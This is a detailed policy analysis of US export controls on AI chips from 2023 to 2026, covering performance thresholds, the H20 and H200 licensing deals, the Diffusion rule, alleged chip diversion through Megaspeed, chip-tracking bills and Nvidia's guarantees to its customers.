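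An H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. If Nvidia had split the design into four chips, each would have had a TPP just under 4,000, below the limit, but its density would still have been about 19. The Bureau therefore applied the full control to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

It also created a lower tier for less powerful chips that were still useful for training. This tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters had to notify the Bureau before shipping these chips to China, so that officials could judge the risk.

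Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was below all of these limits. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a modified H100 with fewer cores. According to specifications reported at its launch, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, or 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. If its die is the same size as the H100's, that performance is spread over a large area, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in the lower tier.

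| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, interpreted the new rule in *All In* (2023) as a message to chip designers: "don't even bother" making a high-performance chip for China, because the rules will catch up. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said that if a chip were redesigned around the limit to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia had already announced the H20 by then. The Biden administration did not restrict the chip during the rest of its term, and the Trump administration first required a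 licence for it in April 2025.

The Bureau also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials had learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The Bureau said it would generally approve sales to any of these countries not under a US arms embargo, but requiring a licence gave Washington something to bargain with.

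Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, recounts that the Emirati technology company G42 got access to Nvidia's chips after months of negotiation, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. Until then the controls had mainly denied chips to China, but in G42's case the US government used the supply of a private company's product to change whom a foreign company did business with.

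### Why a weak chip can still run models well

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 GB/s. Neither rule limited this speed, called memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read that much and an H100 needs 20.9. Each token also requires about 140 billion arithmetic operations, which even the H20 finishes in half a millisecond. With a single user, the H20 could therefore write about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, and the H100's extra arithmetic units would sit idle almost all the time.

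The H20 loses this lead when many people use a chip at once. The chip can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these figures the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45 users. This calculation leaves out the memory traffic that each conversation adds, which favours the H20. In training, a chip processes so much text at a time that arithmetic usually limits its speed, and an H100 could do up to 6.7 times as much work as an H20.

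The 2023 limits therefore held China back much more in training models than in running them. This difference mattered more as labs got better results by letting models write out long reasoning before answering, because each extra token requires another pass through memory.

Allen and Goldston (2025) describe two rules from December 2024 that restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and added 140 companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The ban covered HBM2E and later generations, which Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered. It applied to memory sold separately, which a Chinese chipmaker would need for its own accelerators, but not to the memory already inside an H20.

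### January 2025: quotas for most of the world

A week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its broadest chip export rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The earlier controls depended on how powerful a chip was and where it was going. The Diffusion rule also limited how many chips a country could have. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes a shift from a simple line around China and a few other countries to a system that dictated who could import chips, how many they could import, where they could put the chips and how they had to secure them.

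The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other adversaries could buy practically none. About 120 countries fell in between, including India, Israel, Singapore and many members of NATO.

The Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that each country in the middle tier had an allocation, measured in TPP, for the period to the end of 2027. The allocation was 790 million TPP, which would have covered about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of the faster B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each. A country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. A separate exception for small orders allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Morrison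 Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

Companies could escape the national quotas if they accepted conditions. A large American cloud company could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres in most countries, but it had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country, such as India. A company from the middle tier, such as G42, could apply for a higher limit of its own if it met security standards and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights.

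Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out how much leverage this structure created. The Bureau first restricted sales almost everywhere and then offered exemptions, so data-centre companies had to track their chips and report on them regularly to regain their earlier freedom. Rhodium also warns that the caps might become obsolete as the technology changes.

Nvidia could redesign a chip to fit a performance limit but not to escape a global quota on computing power, so it lobbied against the quota rule. Oracle, one of its largest customers, did the same and called the rule "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". Both companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that countries facing quotas and paperwork might buy from Chinese companies such as Huawei instead, and that the United States would then lose revenue and influence. ITIF (2025), a technology policy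 think tank, also warned that the caps could isolate American firms and create openings for Chinese competitors.

Biden's officials replied that China had no chips to spare. Winter-Levy reports that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and that China was still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones. That was a good answer in January 2025, but the quotas were to last three years, and the answer depended on China staying short of chips for that long. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so it was never tested which side was right.

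### The case for governing AI through chips

In February 2024, between the second rule and the third, Sastry and colleagues published the fullest general argument for controls of this kind. They argue that governments can regulate computing power, or "compute", because it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep it from a buyer), quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain. TPP is one measure of compute already in use, and because the supply chain is concentrated, regulators need the cooperation of only a few companies.

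The paper names three things that governments could do with this control. The first is to gain visibility into who is building what. Cloud companies could report large training runs, and an international registry could record where each AI chip is. The second is to influence allocation, which here is broader than Nvidia's choice of customers and covers which AI systems people build, when, and who builds them. Governments might subsidise computing for beneficial research, spread it more evenly among countries, or slow AI progress as a whole.

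The third use is enforcement, which has the most ambitious proposals. Manufacturers could build chips that link to only a limited number of others, which would keep anyone from assembling a very large cluster. Chips could accept remote commands that enforce a rule, or a risky training run could require the consent of several parties. Many of these ideas needed basic research when the paper came out. Its 19 authors, several of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which would be desirable.

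The US rules used only part of this list. The controls of 2022 and 2023 mostly denied chips to particular buyers. The Diffusion rule added visibility through reporting requirements, and its quotas are a clear case of government allocation.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that monitoring what people run on chips could threaten their privacy, and that reports and registries could leak companies' trade secrets or countries' strategic plans. They add that control over compute could concentrate power in whoever holds it, including a government that misuses it.

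They also worry that the controls might not work. Better algorithms and hardware reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold becomes less meaningful over time. Some narrow models are dangerous even though they need little compute. Controls also give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

The controls made advanced chips more expensive and harder to get in China, but they did not cut off the supply, and evasion was already happening. CSIS's account of the Biden-era controls mentions smuggling operations with single orders worth more than $100 million, some for complete servers. Huawei obtained more than two million advanced chip dies through shell companies, according to the Institute for Progress. Chinese developers also had a legal alternative, since the early controls did not stop them from renting computing from cloud companies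 inside or outside China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence*.

To limit the dangers, the paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy by technical means, and using compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. It also recommends regular reviews of what the controls cover, and legal and procedural safeguards. The Diffusion rule's exception for small orders fits the first recommendation. The paper's concern about concentrated power is harder to address, because foreign buyers had little more say over their place in the American system than start-ups had over their place in Nvidia's queue, and companies and allied governments could comment on the quotas only after the Bureau had issued them.

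### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), before there were any AI chip controls. They argued that global trade and communications networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where others already have. Many people had expected these networks to spread power around, since everyone would depend on everyone else. Companies usually build the hubs for commercial reasons, and a state with legal authority over a hub can then use it against others.

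A state that controls a hub can use it in two ways, which Akimitsu also summarises. It can gather information from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), and it can shut an adversary out (the chokepoint effect). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

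Chip supply fits the theory of weaponized interdependence well. Programmers adopted CUDA because other programmers already used it, and nobody designed it as a tool of foreign policy. The bans of 2022 and 2023 relied on the chokepoint effect, and the Diffusion rule's reporting requirements would also have given Washington something like the panopticon effect.

Farrell and Newman add that a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can use it. The United States had an old system of export licences and a bureau to run it, but other governments controlled some of the hubs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Washington had to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan over sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

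Their main caution is that a state that uses a chokepoint encourages others to build around it. Before October 2022, a Chinese AI company had little commercial reason to choose a domestic accelerator that was slower than Nvidia's and had worse software. Afterwards, it had to consider that the US government might ban whatever it bought next, as happened with the A100 and then the A800. A slower chip can be the better choice if its supply is safer, and each customer that switches helps pay for the next version and its software. The Diffusion rule gave countries such as India a similar but weaker incentive.

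The controls are only partly responsible for China's efforts to replace American chips. In 2014, eight years before the first of these rules, the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the plan needed companies to buy Chinese chips, and the controls pushed Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia towards domestic suppliers.

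## 2025 and 2026: chip sales to China become a matter of bargaining

In May 2025, Trump administration officials announced that they would not enforce the Diffusion rule and promised a replacement, but they left the old rule formally in place for another eighteen months. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were unsure throughout which parts still applied.

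The administration had meanwhile tightened the controls on China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit just under the 2023 limits, but in April 2025 the government began requiring a licence to sell the chip there. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. Three months later the government reversed its decision, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Jensen Huang had met Trump a few days before.

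Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to trade talks in which China agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said the H20 was far from Nvidia's best chip and that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get hooked on American technology. Biden's officials had insisted that the controls were a security measure and not up for negotiation, but after July 2025 China had good reason to think they were negotiable.

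### From 15% to 25%

In August 2025 Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308 chip. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20% and that Huang had talked him down.

The arrangement had an obvious legal problem. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the licensing system bars the Commerce Department from charging for a licence application. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

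On 8 December 2025 Trump offered to allow sales of a much better chip to China in exchange for a larger share. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, the offer covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and the government would take 25%. This time his officials used an import duty to collect the money. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that Trump imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips on 14 January 2026. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new export policy required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they went to China, so they had to enter the country first and the government could tax them as imports.

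Nvidia could afford this because of its high margins. Suppose a chip costs $7,500 to make and Nvidia declares its selling price of $30,000 as its value. The duty is $7,500. If Nvidia pays it without raising the price, it keeps $15,000, which is half the price instead of the three-quarters it would keep without the duty. A supplier with ordinary margins would have lost money on the same terms.

### What the January 2026 rule allowed

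The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the export side of the deal into effect on 15 January 2026. Officials had previously applied a presumption of denial, refusing applications unless they saw a reason to make an exception. They would now judge applications for H200-class chips case by case.

A chip qualified if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, which the earlier rules had not limited, was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of about 15,800, and its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP and a fifth more bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 TPP, only just qualified. Nvidia's B200 exceeded both limits.

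The exporter also had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It had to certify, too, that total shipments of a product to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to screen the people who would use the chips remotely, and exporters had to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries.

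The volume cap was generous. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post from a company that installs data-centre hardware, puts it at up to 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, twice as many as China could make in 2026. The figure is rough and Introl has a commercial interest, but even half as many chips would have matched China's output.

### China sets its own limits

On 24 February, six weeks after the rule took effect, David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). On 14 July his superior, Jeffrey Kessler, told the same committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

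Much of the delay came from Beijing. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying it. They were similarly cautious about the H200. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China cleared the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) ("H200s flow into China; Nvidia admits they bring in under 1% of revenue") that the two companies had received about 10,000 each.

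It was hard to meet both Beijing's condition and Washington's. The January rule eased sales only to users in China and Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. US rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so a Chinese company could perhaps have put its remaining chips there, but few other places would have been acceptable to both governments.

In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200s for China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion of data-centre revenue. Sales picked up in the following quarter, when Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. That was about 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue. In the fiscal year to January 2025, China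 had accounted for about 13% of the company's total revenue.

### November 2026: Nvidia stops and Washington tightens

Colette Kress gave the $2.4 billion figure on 17 November, as interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before. She added that Nvidia was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China and that its forecast assumed no revenue from such sales. The halt in shipments is better evidence than the forecast that the business had stopped, because the August forecast had also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, and $2.4 billion of sales followed.

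Nvidia still had American permission to sell when it halted H200 sales to China. It may have stopped to avoid political trouble, or because it expected Beijing to let in few more chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security, export controls and trade risk the same day, which fits the political explanation somewhat better.

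The day before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security had filed a new rule for publication. Earlier controls dealt mainly with where a chip was, so a Chinese company could usually rent a restricted chip in Malaysia without breaking them. The new rule, in force since 19 November, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

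"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A frontier lab needs many times that for a large training run. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's computing across several linked buildings. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

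The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally removes most of the Diffusion rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Bureau is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

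### Who controlled whom

The US government could stop Nvidia's sales whenever it wanted to, as it did in April 2025.

But Nvidia had a good deal of influence over how the government used this power. Huang negotiated with the president in person, and Technopolis News says the two men brokered the H200 deal. Nvidia may also have influenced officials below the president. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler heads the bureau that is supposed to decide whether such sales are safe. Even so, Nvidia never got permission to sell its Blackwell chips to China, and it had to accept a tax on the older ones.

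The November rule suggests that the Commerce Department then lost some of its control over the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Agencies rarely announce that other parts of the government wrote their rules.

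Sales also needed Beijing's consent, which Nvidia could not win by offering a share of revenue. Washington, Beijing and Nvidia each blocked sales at some point in these two years. Nvidia had considerable power to decide which American cloud companies got scarce chips, but much less power to decide whether buyers in China got them.

### The case for selling, and the case against

Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country". He argues that China has many good AI developers, and that as long as they write for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, their work makes it more useful to everyone else. If they can't get Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's, and other countries may later adopt what they build. He also argues that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a home market without foreign competition, where they can earn the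 money to catch up.

The sales figures give some support to the point about developers. In one quarter of 2026, Chinese customers spent $2.4 billion on a generation of chips that Nvidia had launched four years earlier. They would have been unlikely to buy them if domestic chips and software had been just as good for their work.

The argument about a protected market has held up less well. The United States offered to allow the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China, but the Chinese government kept most of them out. Even when the United States licenses sales, China can admit only enough Nvidia chips to meet its labs' most urgent needs and reserve the rest of the demand for its own manufacturers. James thinks the H200 came too late, because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

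Huang could reply that the controls led Beijing to behave this way and that it would otherwise have bought freely. Nobody can test that claim. China's plan to replace foreign chips dates from 2014, but Chinese AI companies bought mostly from Nvidia until the controls began.

Opponents of the sales say China has talented researchers and plenty of electricity and data, but that its main shortage is advanced chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Introl's figure implies a national total of about 450,000 for 2026, or about 112,000 a quarter.

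Nvidia's H200 sales were much larger relative to China's own chip production than to Nvidia's revenue. At an assumed price of $30,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 60,000 to 80,000 H200s, between half and 70% of what China could make in the same three months. That is also more than the roughly 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion rule would have allowed a country such as India over nearly three years, and the H200 is at least as good as the H100.

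So the trade may have added a great deal to China's supply of computing power, even though it hardly mattered to Nvidia's revenue. Both the price and the production figure are uncertain, but only a large error in them would change this conclusion. The evidence so far favors the opponents on quantities. Huang's argument is about whose technology the world will use in ten years, which one good quarter of sales can't settle.

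Critics also object to the revenue shares themselves, because a payment of $7,500 doesn't make an H200 in China any less of a threat to American security. If the chip isn't a threat, there is no security reason to restrict it. The duty also gives the government a reason to approve sales, although 25% of $2.4 billion in sales would have raised only about $600 million, a trivial amount for the US Treasury. The greater harm is probably to the credibility of the controls. Washington has to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China for the sake of security, which is harder while it takes a share of Nvidia's sales there.

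### Megaspeed and the diversion cases

Chinese companies could get access to many of Nvidia's chips without any of these licences. The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a neocloud in Singapore that rents out Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of an October 2025 investigation by The New York Times, says that Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. US officials were looking into whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export controls.

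Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* gives larger numbers from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including about 136,000 GPUs, more than it appeared to have installed.

The first of two allegations is that Chinese companies used Megaspeed's chips remotely. Megaspeed did rent capacity to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to the same report. Nvidia responded that the controls allowed such cloud services, which was the common reading at the time. However, Morrison Foerster warns that the Bureau's November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this, so some operators may face questions about what they did before the rule.

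The more serious allegation is that some of the chips physically went to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. The gap in the customs records is a reason to investigate, but the unaccounted-for chips could also be in a warehouse or an uncounted data centre. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the company had found no evidence of diversion and that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders.

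The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave a chronology of the case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed months before it told reporters that it had found nothing wrong. A company can drop a customer as a precaution without having found wrongdoing, but Nvidia had evidently taken the suspicions seriously.

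The departments published this account because of a damaging story a week earlier. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Commerce inquiry stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from prosecutors, which would be a normal reason to pause. The joint statement supports that version but does not mention the lawyer. As of 11 November, nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed. Jensen Huang's personal relationship with the head of Megaspeed, which contributed to his resignation that month, made the question of favourable treatment harder to dismiss.

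In the opinion article *The Bank of Nvidia*, Dayen (2026) says there is significant evidence that Nvidia gave Chinese companies access to its Blackwell chips through firms in Singapore. He cites an estimate by Culper Research, a short seller that makes money if Nvidia's shares fall, that such sales made up more than a fifth of Nvidia's revenue. Dayen also says that Nvidia covered up the sales and that its accounting is under investigation.

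Megaspeed alone could account for far less than a fifth. Its recorded imports of $4.6 billion equal about 1.4% of Nvidia's revenue over about the same period, which was roughly $340 billion. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue is large because many customers have their invoices sent there. In fiscal 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore but said that less than 2% of its shipments went there. These figures don't show where the chips ended up.

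Prosecutors have established more in cases unrelated to Megaspeed. The Wire China describes a plea agreement in which a buyer admitted to a scheme that began with an order from Lenovo for over 7,000 H100s and H200s, worth around $160 million. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Under Trump, the Justice Department has charged seventeen people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. Singapore also has a fraud case over servers that probably contained Nvidia chips and went on to Malaysia. When Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) was published, the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination.

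These cases are hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier public claim that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren made that point in a letter to Nvidia's general counsel and the head of its audit committee, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June. She cited the $160 million case and another involving $510 million of servers. The cases show that Nvidia often can't tell where its chips are once a server maker or distributor has resold them, but they don't show that it knew about the smuggling.

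### Bills on chip location and priority for American buyers

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a mechanism that can reveal whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would choose among several methods, including inspections and signals from the chip itself, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an operator could predict them.

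The time a chip takes to reply to a signal limits how far away it can be, because nothing travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in mainland China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked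 about it. Foster's account is plausible, because in December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs, including their location.

Nvidia's firmest public objection is to making chips that can be shut off remotely. In August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators questioned the company about back doors, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no "kill switches" and should never have any. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually find any built-in way to disable a chip. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since few foreign customers would build a data centre around chips that Washington could turn off.

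The security argument is good against a shut-off feature, because someone who stole the keys could disable chips used by hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is much weaker against a location check, because a stolen key might let an attacker learn or fake a chip's position but would not stop the chip from working. The passage Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act requires only a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted.

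Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Microsoft, a large buyer that stood to benefit, supported it. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and Huang said the bill would do the country more harm than the Diffusion rule. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final text that December. A month later the Bureau adopted much the same idea in the H200 rule, which required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.

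The Chip Security Act may become law by the same route. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the next defence bill that the full House and a Senate committee had passed by mid-October. In November, senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, and negotiators expected to release the final text in December.

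## 2025 and 2026: Nvidia invests in its customers and guarantees their debts

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. Nvidia (2026) reported both figures in its August quarterly filing, along with promises to landlords and cloud companies that could cost it more than the shares did.

By then many would-be customers were short of money as well as chips. According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), lenders would fund a neocloud's chips if a hyperscaler had agreed to rent them, usually for five years, but not if the neocloud planned to rent them to start-ups for a few months at a time. Nvidia wanted those smaller buyers, partly because the hyperscalers were developing their own chips. It had an AA credit rating,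 which the neoclouds lacked, so it began to back them with its own credit.

### Who takes the loss

The simplest kind of support is for Nvidia to buy shares in a customer, which can then spend the money on chips. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia could lose its whole investment, but it gains when the shares rise. In the six months to July 2026, such gains came to $23.7 billion, about 17% of its pre-tax profit.

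Nvidia can also agree to rent, at a set price, any computing capacity that a cloud company can't rent to other customers. Nvidia then bears the loss if market rents fall below that price. The cloud company can still repay its lenders, though its owners may earn nothing.

Delayed payment works like a short loan. Nvidia normally expects payment soon after delivery but gives some customers with good credit ratings 90 days to a year to pay. Customers owed it $63.1 billion in July 2026, up from $38.5 billion in January. If a customer failed before paying, Nvidia would lose the money, although buyers with such ratings rarely fail that quickly.

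When a customer defaults on a lease or loan that Nvidia has guaranteed, Nvidia takes the loss instead of the landlord or lender, up to an agreed limit.

Support for resale value protects lenders if the price of used chips falls. Suppose a lender expects to sell a set of chips for $200 million when a loan ends, and Nvidia has guaranteed that value. If the chips sell for only $120 million, Nvidia pays the remaining $80 million. Nvidia could owe this money even if the customer never missed a payment.

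| Support | Nvidia loses money if | Amount in the August 2026 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | the shares fall in value | $99 billion held, $25 billion more promised |
| Promises to buy cloud capacity | the cloud company can't rent it to others for more | $36 billion |
| Leases that Nvidia signed and expects to pass on | nobody takes over the lease | $20 billion |
| Guarantees of rent and power payments | the tenant defaults | up to $108.5 billion |
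| Delayed payment | the customer doesn't pay | part of $63.1 billion in unpaid bills |
| Support for resale value | used chips sell for less than agreed | optional, with no total |

Press totals differ mainly because writers count different things. *"Bank of Nvidia" Has $164.5 Billion Riding on the AI Boom* (Duprey, 2026) repeats a widely quoted figure that is the sum of the guarantees, the capacity promises and the $20 billion of leases. *AI: Nvidia’s $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026) relays The Information's total of more than $170 billion, which also includes about $7 billion of direct investment in neoclouds.

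The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is misleading. The $530 billion matches the sum of all commitments and guarantees in the August filing, but more than half of it was Nvidia's own orders for memory and manufacturing.

The best recent figure for guarantees alone comes from EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), which reports that Nvidia could have to pay up to $118 billion but had paid nothing so far. Up to $105 billion of that relates to OpenAI. That leaves about $13 billion in other guarantees, up from $3.5 billion three months earlier.

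Nvidia is also signing more leases itself. *NVIDIA, the Circle Draws In*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), puts Nvidia's data-centre leases at $74 billion in November. The August filing listed $45 billion of leases that had yet to start, some of them for Nvidia's own engineers. A lease is riskier than a guarantee of the same size because Nvidia owes the rent even if no customer moves in.

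The Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share portfolio has passed $100 billion and counts at least 293 deals since 2023. About $48 billion of the portfolio was in eight listed companies, most of them Nvidia customers, and it included a 10% stake in CoreWeave.

### A floor under the price of computing

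In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a $6.3 billion order that obliges Nvidia, until April 2032, to buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers. CoreWeave could now tell lenders that Nvidia, a very profitable company, would rent its chips if nobody else did. In the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia began to offer similar terms, typically for six years, to more cloud companies.

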